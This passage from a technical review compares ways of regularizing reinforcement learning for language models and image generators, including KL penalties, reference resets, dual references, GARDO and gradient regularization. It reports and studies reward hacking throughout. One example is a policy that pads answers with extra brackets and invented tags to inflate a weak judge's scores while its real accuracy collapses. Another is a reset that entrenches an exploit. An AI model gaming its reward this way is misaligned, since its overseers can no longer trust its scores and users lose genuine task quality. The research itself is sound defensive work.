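With the forward KL, the third step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier solutions. No reward competes with the divergence on those questions, so this avoids GX-Chen and colleagues' objection that a forward KL penalty also narrows the target when β is small. MARA instead preserves alternatives by changing the reward.

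Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. They tested it on Bird, the dataset it was trained on, and on Spider, a different dataset. They also measured how well it still solved mathematics problems, averaging pass@k over six tests with k between 8 and 64. They ran GRPO and DAPO without a KL penalty.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
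|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the usual KL penalty preserved pass@16 about as well as the new divergences. But the new divergences lost less on Spider and almost nothing on mathematics, where the usual penalty did worse than no penalty. A penalty computed on database questions does not directly constrain what a policy writes about mathematics, but this does not explain why adding it made the results worse.

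The method also removes the penalty from hard questions and rehearses only correct answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of divergence. The number of questions the policy rehearses also matters. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to every question, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the untrained model's score, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4.

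Training sometimes raises pass@k. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average pass@k from 65.4 to 67.7, and the Jensen–Shannon version raised it to 70.7. But on AIME 2025, the hardest test, pass@64 fell from 56.7 to 50.0 with GRPO, to 40.0 with the usual KL penalty and to 53.3 with the Jensen–Shannon version.

### New solutions or familiar ones?

The fall in pass@k started a dispute about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The base models could also already sample the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve, while imitating a stronger model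 can add new patterns of reasoning.

Recent measurements mostly show the same tradeoff. In *What Broke & Why*, training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost slightly more problems than it gained, losing 6.3 percent of the problems the base model could solve and newly solving 5.4 percent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internals and concludes that training changes their output probabilities rather than their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

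Other work suggests that training can add more. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that training builds real reasoning ability in smaller models, but at 32 billion parameters mostly makes correct answers easier to sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues and argues that training with a curriculum can improve reasoning capacity.

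Pass@k at large k is an imperfect test of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. A base model with scattered answers benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained model that repeats itself. Conversely, a solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts is new for practical purposes, even though its probability was never zero. Training could reach it gradually if each change in the policy made the next step easier to sample.

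Zhang and colleagues examined which of a trained model's choices produce its gain in pass@1. They let Qwen3-4B's base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered accuracy. The table gives results in percent from a larger set of samples.

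| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappeared at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the combination kept most of the accuracy and solved more problems than the trained model, so making the useful decisions did not require losing as much variety as the trained model did. The combination's lead over the base model at 256 attempts was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues do not take the result as proof that training creates solutions the base model could never write, and in October 2026 they still described the question as open. Their models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the result does not show what much larger training runs add.

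## Moving, loosening or replacing the reference model

A penalty on divergence from a fixed model treats a new solution and a new exploit alike if that model would rarely produce either. Some remedies, such as the chi-squared penalty, separate weights for likelihood and entropy, and the divergences for reasoning, keep the fixed model but change how they penalize divergence from it. The pessimistic imitator makes the fixed model more cautious. Other methods move the reference during training, apply the penalty only to some responses, or replace the penalty with a restraint that uses no reference probabilities. These methods differ in whether they penalize a response because it is unusual or because its reward is unreliable.

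### Resetting the reference

In a *reference reset*, the program copies the current policy into the reference after a set number of updates and continues training. The KL penalty keeps its formula but measures distance from a more recent policy. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, used resets because the growing penalty had begun to outweigh the reward.

If each stage of training reaches its optimum, each reset multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). After k stages the policy is

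π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( k r(y)/β ),

which is also the optimum for a single penalty with coefficient β/k. In theory, resets are therefore only a gradual way of weakening the penalty.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resetting the reference model does more in practice. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, normally resetting the reference every 200 updates. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training comparisons and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

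| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

According to the formula, a β of 0.3 with five stages should match a fixed β of 0.06. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β in steps while keeping the initial reference also helped, but less than resets did.

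Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training took. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew after each reset while the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward became less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's weights, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell. The next stage therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. The link between a smaller gradient and a more accurate reward model is a correlation, but it fits their finding that longer stages gave better results.

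### Two references at once

While the KL penalty ties the policy to the initial model, PPO's limit on each update also ties it to the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the policy can then move only where the two regions overlap, and that the overlap shrinks as training proceeds. They combine the two restraints in one penalty,

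β [ α KL(π ‖ ρ) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ],

where π_t is the policy before the update and α, between 0 and 1, is the initial model's share. This equals a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, with probabilities proportional to ρ^α · π_t^(1−α).

The blend follows the policy but always keeps some weight on the initial model. If rewards stay on the same scale, repeated updates converge to the same policy as a fixed-reference penalty with coefficient αβ. The earlier example of four responses shows how this differs from resets. The fourth response starts out one-tenth as likely as the first, and its reward is 1 point higher. We assume that β is 1 and that each stage reaches its optimum.

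| Stages completed | Fixed reference | Dual reference, α = 0.5 | Reset after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.74 | about 2,200 |

He, Qu and colleagues turned their objective into a form of weighted fine-tuning called DAR. One training step has four parts.

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or AI judge scores them.
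2. The program subtracts the average score for that prompt and rescales the result, which gives each response's advantage A.
3. It gives each response the weight (ρ/π_t)^α · exp(A/β), with an upper limit.
4. It raises the log-likelihood of every response in proportion to its weight.

With α at 0.1, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the initial model keeps half its weight, compared with a thousandth when α is 1.

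The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks using rewards from a larger Qwen model, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. DAR's responses beat the initial model's 92.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 85.2 percent for GRPO. DAR's advantage over GRPO was large for summaries (98.3 against 83.0 percent) and negligible for harmlessness (85.8 against 85.5 percent). DAR also earned more reward at a given divergence, but that comparison favors DAR because the researchers measured its divergence from the blend, which is closer to the policy than the initial model is.

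### When an exploit becomes the reference

The column for resets shows both their appeal and their danger. If the fourth response gets its extra point from an error in the reward, resets make that response dominant, whereas a fixed reference keeps it rare.

Suppose the initial model uses an exploit once in a million responses. A policy that uses it every time diverges from that model by 13.8 nats, which the penalty discourages. If the reference is reset to the current policy when half of the policy's responses contain the exploit, that divergence falls to 0.69 nats. If the reset comes when 99 percent contain it, the penalty instead discourages abandoning the exploit, because a policy that never used it would diverge from the new reference by 4.6 nats.

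When He, Qu and colleagues lowered α in their tests of DAR, the scores rose and the responses grew longer. At α = 0, with no pull toward the initial model, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8 percent of them lacked the token that marks the end. The researchers call this reward hacking. Giving the initial model even a small share, such as 0.1, prevented it.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), on training image generators, likewise warns that a reference that follows the policy drifts away from the pretrained model and raises the risk of hacking. It adds a second penalty toward the fixed initial model. This penalty is weak for low-reward samples, which need large corrections, and strong for high-reward ones, which are likely to exploit loopholes late in training.

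The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* suggests resetting the reference model about every 100 steps only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. If the reference is there to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and raising β or stopping earlier.

### Penalizing only doubtful rewards

A reward that ranks two responses correctly needs no correction, even when the better one is unusual. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generators, therefore applies the KL penalty only to the samples whose rewards look least trustworthy, about 10 percent of each batch.

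To find them, they score every image with two additional reward models that play no part in the reward itself. One estimates aesthetic quality, and the other predicts human preferences. For an image x, the doubt is

U(x) = w(x) − average of w₁(x) and w₂(x),

where w(x) is the share of the batch that x outscores under the proxy reward, and w₁(x) and w₂(x) are the same shares under the other two models. Suppose the proxy rewards legible text, and an image beats 95 percent of the batch on legibility but only 30 and 40 percent on the other scores. Its doubt is 0.60. If it beat 90 and 80 percent on the other scores, its doubt would be only 0.10. Comparing ranks avoids the problem that the models score on different scales.

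GARDO also resets the reference model when the divergence passes a threshold or after a maximum number of updates. To preserve variety, it reinforces good images more strongly the more they differ from others for the same prompt. An image-recognition model turns each image into a list of numbers, and GARDO measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour. It multiplies the image's advantage by that distance only if the advantage is positive, so that bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual. Of two equally good images, one at a distance of 0.3 gets three times the reinforcement of one at 0.1. Unlike inverse probability scaling, this bonus works even when no two outputs are identical.

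The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. GenEval, the proxy reward, measures how well it follows them. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

| Training, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
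| GRPO, KL penalty on every sample | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the unpenalized run's proxy reward with much less damage to image quality, although its HPSv3 score still fell below the untrained model's. The full KL penalty kept quality highest, but that run had also learned less by the same step. GARDO's gain in diversity is partly a result of its design, because the diversity measure and the bonus use the same kind of distance between images.

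He, Ye and colleagues also trained the model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1 percent of the time. After training, the success rate was 9 percent with GRPO and a fairly strong penalty, 28 percent with GRPO and no penalty, and 38 percent with GARDO. The strong penalty therefore limited how well the model learned a task that the original model almost always failed.

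The method can detect an error only if the additional reward models don't share it. He, Ye and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. It would matter for text too, because reward models for text often learn from similar human ratings.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularization, the main proposal of Ackermann and colleagues, needs no reference model. It penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the policy's weights change. The idea is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge may give a high score to one particular string of brackets but not to a slightly different one.

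A training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes responses, and the program computes the ordinary gradient of the loss, g₁.
2. The program moves the weights a tiny distance ε along g₁ and computes the gradient again for the same responses, giving g₂.
3. It restores the weights and updates them using g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The slope is zero exactly at a peak, however narrow the peak, but noise in training keeps the policy slightly off it. If one peak curves ten times as sharply as another, the slope at the same short distance from its top is ten times as steep and the penalty is 100 times as large. Computing the second gradient adds little time. In one of the mathematics experiments, it raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds.

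The link to accuracy depends on the true reward being smooth, so that similar responses deserve similar rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two responses closer than δ never differ by more than d, but the proxy's rewards for them sometimes differ by more than a larger amount K. If such pairs make up a share P of the policy's pairs, the proxy's preference loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

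2 ( σ(K) − σ(d) )² · P,

where σ is the logistic function. With d = 0.1 and K = 2, this is about 0.25 P. The full argument assumes actions that vary continuously, and it is hard to define distance between texts. A proof with one wrong digit is also close to a correct proof in wording but deserves a very different reward.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They used GPT-4.1 nano to supply preferences for the reward model and to judge whether the policy's responses beat the reference answers. The table gives the policy's win rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5 models.

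| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

They ran the procedure three times at 1.5B, with a new fine-tuned model and reward model each time. With the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4 percent against 40.2 for gradient regularization and 38.5 for a fixed reference. In the other two runs, resets did slightly worse than the fixed reference. Three runs are few, but the results are consistent with a reset preserving whatever the policy has learned, good or bad.

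The largest gains came when a weak language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Before training, the 1.5B policy solved 37.5 percent of them. When trained without a penalty, it learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. It reached 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. When a rule-based check replaced the judge, the two results were much closer, at 72.4 and 75.7 percent. The researchers did not tune either penalty for these tests.

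### Distance in the reward model's own terms

Two responses can differ in every word and still have the same strengths and faults. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, therefore measure distance inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. The fine-tuned model's responses form a cloud in this space, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new response at s, they subtract from the reward a multiple of the *Mahalanobis distance*,

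D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

which counts distance relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, a response 2 units from the centre has a distance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The policy may use wording that the fine-tuned model would never choose, at no cost, if the compressed description stays ordinary.

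Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far outside the cloud, while other responses from the trained policy mostly lay within it. This pattern did not appear inside an ordinary reward model, so it depends on the compression.

With Llama 2 7B and the same reward model, GPT-4 preferred the new penalty's responses on 57.0 percent of helpfulness prompts and the KL penalty's on 13.0 percent, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness prompts the margin was narrower, at 30.0 to 24.2 percent. Against training with no penalty, the new penalty's advantage was small for helpfulness (28.2 to 24.2 percent) and clear for harmlessness (39.2 to 16.3 percent). The KL penalty thus seems to have made the policy less helpful, and the new penalty avoided most of that loss. GPT-4 both identified the hacks and judged the responses, so both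 evaluations would miss any form of hacking it failed to recognize.

### Limiting which steps can change

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the KL penalty and limits which parts of an image generator training can change. The generator turns noise into an image in 20 steps. Training adjusts only 5 of them at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. The researchers argue that changing few steps keeps the generator from squeezing its outputs into a small region, and that these steps must include the early ones, which influence the image most. During training, the program also stops unpromising images partway and branches the promising ones into several versions.

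On prompts about animals, iADD scored about the same as two GRPO-based methods on the training reward, which measured agreement with the prompt. On a combined measure of reward and diversity, it scored 83.7 percent, against 39.3 and 43.7 percent for the other two. In the main image test, iADD's images were still less diverse than the untrained model's.

A test with furnished rooms gives better evidence about hacking, because it measures something the reward did not cover. The researchers rewarded layouts in which a television stand faced a bed, then counted rooms with colliding furniture. At equal reward, 59.2 percent of rooms had collisions with iADD and 63.4 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the steps, up from 53.9 percent before training. The main comparisons include no run with a KL penalty. They show that iADD can preserve more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning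 when neither uses the penalty, but not that iADD protects better than the penalty would.

### Unusual or unreliable?

Resets and gradient regularization are the only two of these methods tested in the same experiment. In nearly every other case, the researchers who proposed a method also ran and tuned the methods they compared it with, on language models of at most 8 billion parameters or on images. The reported margins are therefore a poor basis for ranking the methods. It is clearer what each method penalizes, and the table shows this for three kinds of response.

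| Restraint | Good response, rare under the initial model | Exploit, rare under the initial model | Exploit, common under the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, fixed reference | Large penalty | Large penalty | Small penalty |
| KL with resets | Large until a reset adopts it | Large until a reset adopts it | Small penalty |
| Dual reference | Shrinks but never disappears | Shrinks but never disappears | Small penalty |
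| GARDO's selective penalty | Usually none | Large if other reward models disagree | Small even if they disagree |
| Gradient regularization | None where reward changes gradually | Large where reward changes sharply | Large where reward changes sharply |
| Distance inside the reward model | None if its description is ordinary | Large if its description is unusual | Small penalty |

iADD has no row because it limits changes to the generator and does not penalize particular outputs.

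Resets and the dual reference still penalize unusual outputs and only change what counts as usual. GARDO applies the penalty based on uncertainty about the reward, but the size of the penalty still depends on the reference. Miao and colleagues' penalty also measures unusualness, in a space meant to ignore harmless differences. Gradient regularization comes closest to targeting only the reward's unreliability. In the summarization task, a strong gradient penalty moved a policy to responses on which the reward model was more accurate than on the policy's initial ones. Neither the KL penalty nor resets did this.

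But a reward can be unreliable without being sharp. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could have a broad, flat peak in the wrong place, and that their method might then steer the policy toward it. Raters' preference for familiar text could plausibly cause such an error. The preference raises the reward gradually as text becomes more predictable, other reward models trained on human ratings would probably share it, and it favours ordinary responses. A policy could therefore become dull without triggering any of these restraints.
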